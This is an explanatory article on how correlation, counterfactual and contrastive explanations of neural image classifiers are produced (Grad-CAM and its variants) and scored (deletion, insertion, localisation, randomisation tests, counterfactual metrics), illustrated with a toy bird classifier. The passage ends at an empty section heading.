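# How correlation, counterfactual and contrastive explanations of AI models are evaluated, and why their metrics differ

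## Three questions an explanation can answer

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers that people can't read as reasons. The field of explainable AI developed in response to this problem. Its methods take a trained model and one of its decisions and produce something a person can inspect, such as a heat map laid over the picture, a ranking of features, or an altered picture that gets a different label. An explanation can look convincing and still misdescribe the model, so researchers need to test it, and the right test depends on which question the explanation answers.

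*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022), a survey of methods for visual data, proposes sorting explanations by the question they answer. Correlation explanations answer "Why P?", where P is the network's prediction. Counterfactual explanations answer "What if not P?", and contrastive explanations answer "Why P, rather than Q?", where Q is some other class. The survey also reported that the metrics that test an explanation against the network itself all evaluated answers to "Why P?".

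### What a classifier computes

For each class it knows, a classification network computes a raw score, the logit. Its prediction is the class with the largest logit. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With y(c) for the logit of class c and p(c) for its probability,

p(c) = exp(y(c)) / Σ exp(y(j)), summing over all classes j.

A made-up classifier with three classes is enough to follow the arithmetic. It looks for three parts of a bird: the body b, the bill k and the neck n, each equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if somebody has removed it. The logits are

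- spoonbill: 3b + k + n
- flamingo: 1 + 3b − k − n
- fox: 1.5

With all three parts present, the logits are 5, 2 and 1.5, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, so the model predicts spoonbill. The body raises both birds' scores equally, while the bill and the neck raise the spoonbill's score and lower the flamingo's. No part of the picture affects the fox's score.

A class's probability can change even when its logit doesn't, because softmax computes each probability from the logits of all the classes. If the fox's logit rose to 5, the spoonbill's logit would stay at 5 but its probability would drop to about 0.49. An explanation of the logit therefore may not explain the probability.

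Most of the methods below also need gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of its error, called the loss, with respect to every learned parameter, then adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. They compute these gradients with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel or any quantity inside the network. In the bird classifier, the gradients for body, bill and neck are 3, 1 and 1 for the spoonbill logit, 3, −1 and −1 for the flamingo logit, and all 0 for the fox logit. A feature attribution is a method that turns such information into one number per input feature. Showing these numbers as colours over an image produces a saliency map.

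### The child, the ornithologist and the fox

AlRegib and Prabhushankar introduce their questions with a photograph of a spoonbill, which the network labels correctly. A child who has never heard of the bird asks why it is a spoonbill. The saliency map highlights the pink, round body and the flat beak, and the child learns something from it. The map is less useful to an ornithologist, because flamingos have the same body shape and colour. The ornithologist asks why the network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo, and the map for that question highlights the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape. The third questioner, a fox, asks why the animal is not a fox, and the map highlights every part of the bird.

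Only Q changes between these questions, while the picture and the prediction stay the same. The literature calls the alternative Q a foil. *Stochastic Surprisal* (2023), a later paper in the same line of work, adds more foils. The difference lies in the colour of the feathers when the foil is a crane, and in the neck and legs when it is a pig.

The survey illustrates "What if?" with a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network labels "bullmastiff". When the question is what would happen if the bullmastiff were not in the image, the heat map moves to the cat. The survey interprets this to mean that the network would then have based its decision on the cat.

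The survey calls all three types of explanation "observed" because the decision has already happened and the method explains it from the trained network, without running causal experiments on the data. To test whether neck shape causes the label, an experimenter would have to intervene by making pictures that differ only in the neck. Statisticians write the probability of an outcome Y under such an intervention as Pr(Y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody set the value x rather than observed it. AlRegib and Prabhushankar consider such experiments long, complex and often impractical, and for some data they are impossible. One of their examples is a network that has to recognise geological faults in a seismic section, an image of underground rock layers, where nobody can remove the fault from the rock and record the section again.

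This is also why these are called "correlation" explanations. The method returns only features associated with the label, even though "Why spoonbill?" sounds like a causal question, and the pink body is associated with flamingos too. A gradient describes exactly how the network's score responds to a very small change, but not what makes a bird a spoonbill.

### One mechanism, three maps

The three heat maps in the survey come from a single procedure. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) built it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid (14 by 14 in some of the networks they used) that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. They chose this layer as a compromise, because its features are the most abstract ones that still have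 a position in the image. The fully connected layers that follow discard position.

Write A(m,i,j) for the entry of feature map m at row i and column j, and Z for the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM takes the logit of the predicted class, before softmax, and averages its gradients over each feature map to get a weight:

w(m) = (1/Z) Σ ∂y(P)/∂A(m,i,j), summing over all positions.

It then adds up the feature maps according to their weights and sets anything negative to zero:

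map(i,j) = max(0, Σ w(m) A(m,i,j)), summing over all feature maps m.

Enlarging this to the size of the photograph gives the heat map that answers "Why P?". An operation called ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the map keeps only the places that raise the class's score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes included more than the object in question.

They also used these maps to find bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training pictures came from an image search, and the network's accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90%.

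The second map requires one minus sign. Selvaraju and colleagues negate the gradients,

w(m) = −(1/Z) Σ ∂y(P)/∂A(m,i,j),

and leave the rest as it was. The survey's name for the result is Counterfactual-CAM. Since only the sign differs, the two maps are the two halves of one sum. Where Σ w(m) A(m,i,j) is positive, Grad-CAM shows it and Counterfactual-CAM shows zero, and where it is negative the reverse holds.

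The third map comes from Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. Their method, Contrast-CAM, replaces the logit with a loss J(P,Q), the penalty the network would receive in training if it predicted P and the right answer were Q:

w(m) = (1/Z) Σ ∂J(P,Q)/∂A(m,i,j).

(The 2022 survey prints this gradient with respect to the layer's weights. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023), in *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, write it with respect to the feature maps, as Grad-CAM requires.)

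For classifiers, J is cross-entropy, which here equals −log p(Q). Its gradient is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities, minus the gradient of y(Q). When the network is nearly certain of P, that average is close to the gradient of y(P), so the method computes approximately the gradient of y(P) − y(Q), the margin by which P's logit exceeds Q's. Features that support both classes equally cancel out.

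The bird classifier shows the cancelling. Suppose each part has a feature map of its own, with the value 1 at the place where the part sits, and leave out the common factor 1/Z. The maps then have these values:

| Map | Body | Bill | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for spoonbill | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual-CAM for spoonbill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast-CAM, spoonbill rather than flamingo | 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
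| Contrast-CAM, spoonbill rather than fox | 2.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The bird's body is the main part of the answer to "Why spoonbill?". It is absent from the answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" but reappears when the contrast is with a fox. The answers for the ornithologist and the fox match those in the survey's cartoon.

The experiments on real networks follow the same pattern, but most foils add little. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so one prediction has 999 possible foils. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 maps for the bullmastiff picture and found most of them alike. With a golf ball or a minibus as the foil, the map highlights the dog's face, which is roughly what Grad-CAM shows. Only a similar class, such as another breed of dog, produces a more specific map; with a boxer as the foil, it highlighted the snout. They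 also set Q equal to P, which makes the formula pick out whatever keeps the network from being fully certain of P. The map then highlighted the cat.

Q can be a score instead of a class. One of the networks in the same paper scores image quality from 0 to 1 and gave 0.58 to a compressed photograph of a lighthouse. With mean squared error as the loss, one can ask why the score was 0.58 rather than 0.75, and the map marks distortions in the lighthouse. If one asks why the score was not 1, the map also marks the cliff and parts of the sky. Grad-CAM highlighted more or less the whole picture.

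### Two things called "counterfactual"

The table has a row of zeros because no part of the bird counts against "spoonbill", so the map made from negated gradients is blank. Removing the bill and the neck still changes the prediction, because the logits become 3, 4 and 1.5 and the classifier answers "flamingo". That altered bird is a counterfactual explanation in the more common sense of the term, a changed input that gets a different prediction.

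The blank map also reveals a disagreement about what Counterfactual-CAM shows. Selvaraju and colleagues claimed only that removing what is in the highlighted regions makes the model more confident in the class under study, which follows from the formula to a first approximation. AlRegib and Prabhushankar made the stronger claim that the highlighted regions are those the network would have used if the predicted object had been absent. Both readings fit the picture with the dog and the cat, since the cat lowers the score for "bullmastiff" and is also the obvious next thing to classify. But the readings can differ in other cases. When all its parts are removed, the made-up bird has logits of 0, 1 and 1.5 and is classified as a fox because of a constant, which no heat map could locate. The first reading is therefore more reliable.

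The survey groups both kinds of counterfactual together. Its table of methods lists Counterfactual-CAM, which produces a heat map of evidence against P, alongside a 2019 method by Goyal and colleagues that replaces parts of the image with parts of another image until the label changes. These explanations have to be evaluated differently. An edited image can be checked directly by running the model on it, but a heat map doesn't provide a new input, so the evaluator must first decide what to do with the highlighted pixels.

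*DiffCAM* (2025) illustrates how far a model's sensitivity to a feature can differ from the change that would alter its output. A model predicts from reading and writing scores whether a student passes, and its output is more sensitive to writing. Grad-CAM-family methods therefore rate writing as more important when they explain why one particular student failed. But this student already writes as well as the average passing student. The student's reading score is low, and raising it to the passing group's level would change the result.

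### Contrast in philosophy and psychology

The contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?", is much older than heat maps. In 1990, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton named P the fact and Q the foil. His *Making a Difference* starts from the observation that people accept different explanations of the same event, such as a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in another year, while the government's failure to keep reserves may explain why it struck India rather than another country. Both are causes of the famine, and which of them explains it depends on the foil.

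The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. On his account, which Lipton discusses, explaining this contrast means citing a cause of going to Monash that would not have been a cause of going to Oxford. The invitation from Monash qualifies, but the wish to be among good friends does not, because Lewis had good friends in both places. The spoonbill's pink body fails to answer the ornithologist's question for the same reason. Lipton thought this was too weak a condition, because if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet it without explaining why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton therefore requires a cause that made the difference, which usually means one with no counterpart in the case of the foil.

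Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this literature to the attention of computer scientists. After reviewing work in philosophy and psychology, Miller concludes that people's why-questions are contrastive even when nobody states the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than having Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. A contrastive answer can also be short. To explain why a classifier of arthropods labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing the eyes, wings or stinger.

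If Miller is right, "Why P?" is more a contrastive question with the foil left out than a separate question. Using "not P" as the foil does not help much. Lipton argued that explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to listing all the causes of P, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the related point that the foil people have in mind is only a part of "not P". Thirst, for example, explains why somebody drank something rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber instead regard plain "why" questions as real questions without a foil, which people typically ask out of curiosity. The child in front of the spoonbill would be an example.

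Foils and counterfactuals are easy to confuse because both concern things that did not happen. Miller separates them by their place in the causal chain. A foil is another outcome, such as the label "flamingo" instead of "spoonbill". A counterfactual, as theories of causation use the term, is the absence of a cause, such as the same bird without its bill. One can ask what favoured spoonbill over flamingo in the picture as it is, or what would happen to the label if the picture were different. The second question doesn't require a particular rival class.

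In practice, counterfactual and contrastive explanations overlap. If an image is edited until the network answers "flamingo", then "flamingo" is already the foil. *Counterfactual-Based Saliency mAP* alters the input this way to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" and derives from the change one heat map for P and one against Q. With only two classes, only one foil is possible. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the two kinds of explanation are distinct when there are many classes and blur when there are two.

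### Are the three kinds together complete?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar also argue that a correlation, a counterfactual and a contrastive explanation together form a complete explanation, one that accounts for all of the network's class probabilities. They support this with a derivation for two classes.

The prediction must be P or Q, so Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = 1. Let F stand for the features that lead the network to P, and G for those that lead it to Q. Splitting each probability according to whether those features are involved, and rearranging with Bayes' theorem, gives

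1 = Pr(F | P) Pr(P) + Pr(G | Q) Pr(Q) + Pr(not-F | P) Pr(P) + Pr(not-G | Q) Pr(Q).

On their slides, Prabhushankar and AlRegib assign the first term to correlation, the second to contrast and the last two to counterfactuals. The survey concludes that the complete explanation is the sum of the three maps.

The identity holds for any F and G. Given P, either F holds or it does not, so the two terms with Pr(P) always add up to Pr(P), and likewise for Q. Let F and G both be "a fair coin lands heads", and let Pr(P) be 0.95. The terms are 0.475, 0.025, 0.475 and 0.025, which add up to 1 even though the coin flip explains nothing about the network.

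The terms are also hard to match to the maps. The survey describes its maps as maximising these probabilities, but Pr(F | P) and Pr(not-F | P) sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The term for contrast, Pr(G | Q), does not include P. It looks like the correlation question asked about the other class, "Why Q?". Elsewhere the survey defines contrastive features as the intersection of those for P and those for Q. For a spoonbill and a flamingo, that would be the pink body, which is what the ornithologist did not want. On the slides, Prabhushankar and AlRegib instead describe them as features that lead to P but not to Q. That description fits the question and what Contrast-CAM computes, but it still does not match the G of the identity.

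The derivation also doesn't connect the probabilities to the heat maps. Grad-CAM and its two variants compute weighted sums of filter responses, and nobody has shown that these sums estimate Pr(F | P) or any of the other terms. The survey offers a visual check on the seismic section, where the three maps together highlight everything, and treats this as validation of the formula. But Grad-CAM and Counterfactual-CAM are the positive and negative parts of the same sum, so together they would cover every place where that sum is not zero, even for a network with random weights.

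These methods are complete in the weaker sense that they cover the range of questions one can ask. They produce a map for each of the three questions about any class a network has learned, even one that doesn't appear in the image, but this doesn't establish whether any of the maps is correct.

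## The 2022 claim that two of the three kinds had no metrics

We can check a classifier's label against the label supplied with the photograph, but we can't check a heat map the same way, because no photograph comes with a record of the network's reasons. AlRegib and Prabhushankar treat this as the central difficulty in evaluating explanations. They sort the ways of dealing with it into three groups, adapted from a scheme five years older. Their claim about missing metrics concerns one of those groups.

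### Where the evaluation scheme came from

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that much early work on interpretability relied on the attitude "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how much of the real situation they keep. Application-grounded evaluation measures how well real users do their real work with the system's help, for instance how well doctors make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no people. It scores a formal property used as a proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property is a good proxy.

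One of their human-grounded tasks, counterfactual simulation, is already a test for "What if?". A person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what must change for the model to give a different output. Suppose someone sees the bird classifier's heat map for "spoonbill", with 3 on the body and 1 each on the bill and neck, and has to change the answer to "flamingo" by removing parts. The solution is to remove the bill and the neck and keep the body. Someone following the map would remove the body first, but then the flamingo's logit can't rise above 1, while the fox's is 1.5, so no further removal produces "flamingo".

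AlRegib and Prabhushankar also sort evaluation methods into three groups, but divide them differently. In direct human evaluation, people judge the explanation itself, for example by choosing the better of two heat maps. In indirect application evaluation, researchers score the explanation on a substitute task that has its own reference answers. If people have outlined the dog in a photograph, researchers can measure how well the heat map matches the outline, and if an eye tracker has recorded where people look, they can correlate the map with their gaze. In targeted network evaluation, researchers use the explanation to change the network's input or to train the network, and observe the result. Prabhushankar and AlRegib's example, from a 2023 lecture, is masking a picture of a spoonbill according to the heat map and checking whether the network still classifies it as a spoonbill.

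The older scheme had two categories that involved people and one that didn't. The newer one puts all human judgement of explanations in one group and separates stand-in tasks from tests on the network. Its groups differ in what the explanation must match: a viewer's opinion, people's annotations, or the network's behaviour. This helps in judging faithfulness, because a heat map can fit a dog's outline perfectly and still misdescribe a network that recognises dogs by their leads. The newer scheme also drops the requirement that people first validate the stand-in. To justify tests on the network, AlRegib and Prabhushankar cite the developers of RISE, a 2018 heat-map method. They argued that an explanation should give an insider's view of the network's decision, which need not resemble a person's reasoning.

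The groups aren't clearly separated. The survey counts the masking test as a stand-in task because it measures how well a map locates the object, but the lecture presents it as a test on the network. The survey's text also lists under network evaluation an experiment in which people use a network's counterfactual explanations to learn to tell birds apart, but its table doesn't give that method a tick for network evaluation.

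### Seventeen methods and their evaluations

The table covers 17 methods. Its ticks add up as follows, and one method can count in several columns.

| Kind of explanation | Methods | Judged by people | Stand-in task | Tested on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 12 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrastive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The column for human judgement is weaker evidence than it looks. AlRegib and Prabhushankar note that only three of the methods were tested in trials with people. (They count ten methods with human evaluation, but their table has 13.) In the trial for Grad-CAM, 43 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk compared two explanations for each of 90 image-question pairs. For the other methods, human evaluation means that the researchers published some heat maps, which they may have picked because they looked good.

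Only three methods have a tick for a test on the network. Two are correlation methods: RISE, which feeds the network many masked copies of an image, and Causal-CAM, a 2021 method meant to separate causes from context in a Grad-CAM map. The third is a contrastive method by the survey's authors, tested for robustness. They trained a small extra classifier on contrastive features and reported that accuracy rose by 4% on a set of noisy pictures and by 5.2% on pictures from unfamiliar sources. These results are evidence that contrastive features help recognition, but they don't measure how good any particular answer to "Why P, rather than Q?" is, because computing them doesn't require checking which part of the bird a map marks.

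### The claim and the reason for it

AlRegib and Prabhushankar list three metrics for tests on the network, all from the papers on RISE and Causal-CAM. Two delete or insert the pixels that a map marks and record the network's accuracy or its probability for the class, and the third measures how well features transfer. They point out that all three are for correlation explanations, and add that there were "no specific evaluation metrics designed for observed counterfactual or contrastive explanations".

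The reason given for the claim is that metrics follow from tasks, and nobody had defined the tasks for counterfactual and contrastive explanations. For "Why spoonbill?", the task is to remove what the map marks and check that the spoonbill's probability falls. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", someone must first decide whether the removal should lower the spoonbill's score, raise the flamingo's, or narrow the gap between them. These measurements can give different results. Removing the body from the made-up bird lowers the spoonbill's logit from 5 to 2, but the flamingo's falls by the same amount, so the gap stays at 3. Defining a task for Counterfactual-CAM is harder still, because its inventors' description of what its maps show differs from the survey's.

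The metrics for correlation explanations were not settled either. AlRegib and Prabhushankar found no consensus on which network task to use, and they criticise the existing metrics using a scan from a Covid-19 patient. Grad-CAM and Causal-CAM both miss the region that shows the disease, but Causal-CAM gets better deletion and insertion scores because the network is more confident when given only the region Causal-CAM marks. AlRegib and Prabhushankar present this as a failure of the metrics, but they also conclude that the network had learned the wrong features. If they are right about the network, a faithful map should mark those wrong features, so the fault lay with the classifier and the metrics were measuring faithfulness correctly.

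### How far the claim held in 2022

The context of the sentence about missing metrics suggests a narrower meaning than its wording, which covers every metric for two kinds of explanation. The sentence comes at the end of a passage on network tests, in a survey of image classifiers whose main examples are heat maps.

The broad version of the claim was wrong about tabular data, where counterfactual explanations already had metrics. For a row of figures, such as a loan application, a counterfactual explanation is a changed row, and the obvious test is to run the model on it. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) defines measures of whether the changed rows get the intended prediction, how close they stay to the original and how much they differ from each other, and offers them for evaluating any counterfactual method. *Counterfactual Explanations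 and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, lists much the same measures as the ones commonly used.

The claim was also wrong about altered images. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) reviewed metrics that at least two publications had already applied to images. One of them, target-class validity, is the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the intended class. It tests the explanation on the network as directly as deletion does. The survey's counterfactual group includes the image-editing method of Goyal and colleagues, so both a task and a metric existed for that method. However, the method would always pass this test because it edits an image until the label changes.

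For heat maps, the closest thing to a counterexample is *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020). *SCOUT* calls its explanations "discriminant" and "counterfactual", but the maps answer the contrastive question "Why A but not B?" by marking regions that are informative about A and uninformative about B. To score the maps, Wang and Vasconcelos built an answer key from photographs of 200 kinds of bird, in which annotators had located 15 parts, such as the beak and the throat, and described their attributes. They computed how much each part differs between every pair of species, then kept the 80% of combinations of species pair and part with the largest differences as the parts a good map should mark.

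On one widely used network, their method reached a precision of 0.84 when the foil was a random species, against 0.76 for the method of Goyal and colleagues. The figures fell to 0.64 and 0.56 with a harder foil, the species that a smaller network had predicted, which is more likely to resemble the right one. In a separate experiment, people learned to distinguish two warblers from ten pairs of pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. They then classified 95% of new pictures correctly, compared with 77% for people who saw the whole pictures highlighted and 60% for those who saw random regions highlighted.

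Contrastive heat maps had therefore been scored two years before the survey, but only on a proxy task. The answer key marks where two species differ, and the network may rely on something else. If a network tells two albatross species apart by the colour of the sea behind them, a map that accurately shows this will score badly. These comparisons are consistent with the narrower claim that the known network-level metrics for heat maps all evaluated answers to "Why P?".

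### Many metrics, few established ones

In December 2023, Prabhushankar and AlRegib's lecture on evaluation still taught only network tests of the kind "Is this still a spoonbill?". Other researchers had meanwhile proposed many metrics. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues made the most extensive count in *Unifying VXAI* (2025, revised January 2026), a review of evaluation without human subjects. They searched databases up to 15 January 2025, followed references back to earlier papers and screened 866 papers in full. They found 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged the proposals into 41 groups.

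Dembinsky and colleagues judge 25 of the groups usable for feature attributions, all with direct support in the literature. They also judge 25 groups, many of them the same ones, usable for example explanations, which include counterfactuals as well as typical or influential examples. Only 15 of these have support in the literature, and the other ten are metrics they think could be adapted.

The review's count of 15 is well above zero, but it overstates how often researchers test counterfactual explanations against the model. The review classifies eight of the 15 as independent of the model, such as the diversity of a set of examples. The group of metrics that check whether the model gives a changed input the intended prediction comes from 18 papers. For feature attributions, the group of tests that alter the input as the explanation directs and observe the output comes from 75. These are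 counts of papers that proposed a metric or a variant, so they reflect how often metrics were proposed more than how often they were used.

The review sorts explanations into five types: feature attributions, concepts, examples, simple surrogate models and explanations in words. Contrastive explanations are not a separate type. Two of the 41 groups have "contrastivity" in their names, with two and five papers respectively, but their only documented uses are for feature attributions. A contrastive heat map would have to count as a feature attribution too, and readers cannot use the classification to look up the metrics that take a foil into account.

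Dembinsky and colleagues also report that Bayrak and Bach (2024), in *Evaluation of Instance-based Explanations*, list 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone. This is consistent with the figure of 41, which counts groups of metrics rather than individual ones. Bayrak and Bach's software package, CEval, computes 14 metrics, described as "established" in its documentation. One of them, validity, is the fraction of changed inputs that flip the prediction. Most of the others compare the changed input with the original, with the training data or with other changed inputs, and so reveal little about how the model reached its decision.

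Counterfactual metrics existed around the time of the survey, but they were far from established. Researchers widely share an established metric, have tested it against something independent of it, and can rely on its scores to mean the same thing across studies. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, examined 100 counterfactual methods. Only 40 of the papers compared their method with any alternative, even counting those that only compared variants of their own algorithm, and researchers had tested only 21% of the methods on users. Keane and colleagues concluded that the choice of metrics rested largely on intuition, and proposed a standard set. Hvilshøj and colleagues described one metric for altered images as "somewhat established" because several papers had reported it. However, computing it requires auxiliary networks, and they knew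 of none that were publicly available, so each team had to train its own and the scores might not be comparable.

Researchers now share more terms but often still define them with different formulas. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, measures validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists seven "widely used" metrics. Only proximity and sparsity appear under the same names in both, and their definitions differ. In *CEL*, sparsity is the fraction of features that changed, and proximity for continuous features is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. In the other paper, sparsity is the number of changed features, and proximity is the sum of the absolute changes. If the made-up bird loses its bill and neck, and one treats the parts as ordinary numbers, *CEL*'s formulas give a sparsity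 of 0.67 and a proximity of 1.41, while the other paper's formulas give 2 for both.

Even if evaluators all used the same formula for a metric, the metric might not be independent of what a method optimises. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that many counterfactual methods search for a changed input by directly optimising its closeness to the original and its plausibility. Evaluators then score the result on the same properties, so a good score may only show that the optimisation worked. The 2019 work on diverse counterfactuals avoided this by deliberately choosing evaluation metrics that differed from what its method optimised.

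## Scoring correlation explanations

If a heat map marks the pixels that led a network to its prediction, removing them should lower the score for the predicted class, and showing the network only those pixels should keep the score high. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned these two expectations into the deletion and insertion metrics, which researchers still use in 2026.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

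The deletion metric scores a heat map that explains a trained network's predicted class for an image. The evaluator ranks the pixels by their value on the map and records the network's probability for the class on the intact image. The evaluator then sets the highest-ranked batch of pixels to zero, records the new probability, and repeats with the next batch until the image is blank. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map makes the curve fall early, so a lower score is better.

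Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image. The evaluator restores the original pixels, again starting with the highest-ranked, and takes the area under the curve. Unlike in deletion, a higher score is better. Prabhushankar and AlRegib treat deletion as an approximate test of whether the marked pixels are necessary for the network's prediction, and insertion as an approximate test of whether they are sufficient.

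The made-up bird classifier has only three features, so one part can go at each step. To keep the arithmetic simple, read the spoonbill's logit instead of its probability. If the body goes first, then the bill and the neck, the logit runs 5, 2, 1, 0. Over three equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives an area of

(1/3) × (5/2 + 2 + 1 + 0/2) ≈ 1.83.

Removing the bill and neck before the body gives logits of 5, 4, 3 and 0 and an area of about 3.17. The body-first ranking therefore gets the better deletion score, which is correct because the body contributes 3 to the logit and the other parts contribute 1 each. The body-first ranking also scores better on insertion. Restoring the body first gives logits of 0, 3, 4 and 5 and an area of about 3.17, while restoring it last gives 0, 1, 2 and 5 and an area of about 1.83. Each insertion area here equals 5 minus the deletion area for the same ranking,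 because every part adds a fixed amount to the logit regardless of which other parts are present. In a real network the parts interact, so a map can do well on one score and badly on the other.

Both scores use only the order of the features. A map with the values 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with 300, 2 and 1, although the second assigns far more importance to the first feature. Ignoring the size of the values also makes the scores sensitive to noise when many values are close together. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains its own method's slightly worse insertion result this way: the method spreads importance over many words, so small errors were enough to change their order.

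How spread out a map is also affects its results. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, where the model's score has to fall fast, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more of the useful secondary detail. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion also tends to favor spread-out maps in networks that divide an image into regions, so it did not rank methods by insertion alone.

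Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the metrics together with a heat-map method, also named RISE. On ImageNet photographs and a standard 50-layer network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. To make each map, RISE applies 8,000 random masks to the image and averages them, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. RISE therefore builds its maps from the kind of measurement that the metrics use, which may explain part of its lead.

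### Pixel flipping and masked accuracy

Deletion belongs to an older family of tests called pixel flipping. The evaluator removes features in order of importance and tracks the model's output, once starting with the most relevant features and once with the least relevant. If the explanation is good, the output in the second run stays stable through many removals. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adapted the procedure to language models, which read text as a series of short pieces called tokens. Its version "removes" up to 20% of the tokens by leaving each one in place but preventing every other position in the text from drawing on it.

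Masked accuracy is the share of images the network still classifies correctly when it sees only the regions the map marks. Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn that this metric favors larger maps because they leave more of the image visible. A map that marked the whole image would lose no accuracy.

One way around this is to account for the amount of visible information. In *Extracting Causal Visual Features for Limited Label Classification*, which introduced Causal-CAM, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021) plotted accuracy against the compressed size of the masked image, as a share of the original's. Their networks classified lung scans as Covid-positive or Covid-negative. They measured accuracy because, with only two classes, the probability rarely drops far even after most of the pixels are removed. What they call deletion keeps the highlighted pixels and blanks the rest, the reverse of what Petsiuk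 and colleagues do. On average, Causal-CAM's regions took 15% fewer bits than Grad-CAM's and gave 3% higher accuracy.

In the same paper, Prabhushankar and AlRegib also tested whether features found with one network help others. They masked scans according to one network's maps and gave the masked scans to four other networks, at five thresholds each. With maps from an 18-layer network, Causal-CAM led to higher accuracy in 19 of the 20 comparisons. With maps from a 34-layer network, their figures show higher accuracy for Causal-CAM in only seven comparisons and equal accuracy in two. Causal-CAM's regions were smaller throughout, so even a tie counts in its favour, but its advantage in accuracy depended on which network supplied the maps.

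### Localisation scores

Localisation scores compare a heat map with a hand-drawn annotation. In the pointing game, the evaluator counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the box drawn around the object. The score is the hit rate, averaged over the classes. Other scores use the whole map. The evaluator keeps the region above a threshold and divides its overlap with the box by the total area the two cover.

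Neither calculation runs the network on a changed image, so neither can show whether the network used what is in the box. For the network that recognises dogs by their leads, a faithful map would lose points for marking the lead. A good map should score high if the network relies on objects, but the evaluator would have to know already that it does. The score also doesn't detect errors inside the box. An annotator's box around the spoonbill would contain the body, the bill and the neck, so a map that peaks on any of them scores a hit, even if it ranks the three parts in the wrong order.

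Localisation scores can still be useful for checking whether an explanation points to what people consider the right evidence. A hospital may want to check this for a diagnostic system. But a low score can mean either that the map misrepresents what the network used or that the network used the wrong evidence, and the score alone can't show which.

### Randomisation tests

A map can look convincing without depending on the network at all. An edge detector traces the outline of the spoonbill in any photograph, and the result resembles many published heat maps. Randomisation tests, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 as "sanity checks", catch this failure. The evaluator computes a map, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, computes the map again and compares the two. Random weights erase what the network had learned, so a map that stays the same can't have reflected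 it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a second version, which scrambles the labels in the training data instead.

In the bird classifier, scrambling the weights could change the spoonbill's coefficients from 3, 1 and 1 to −0.5, 2 and 0.3. Grad-CAM's map would then move from the body to the bill, while the edge detector's map would stay the same. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights as the seed for a random pattern would also pass, so the test can rule out bad methods but can't rank the ones that remain.

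### The objection to masked images

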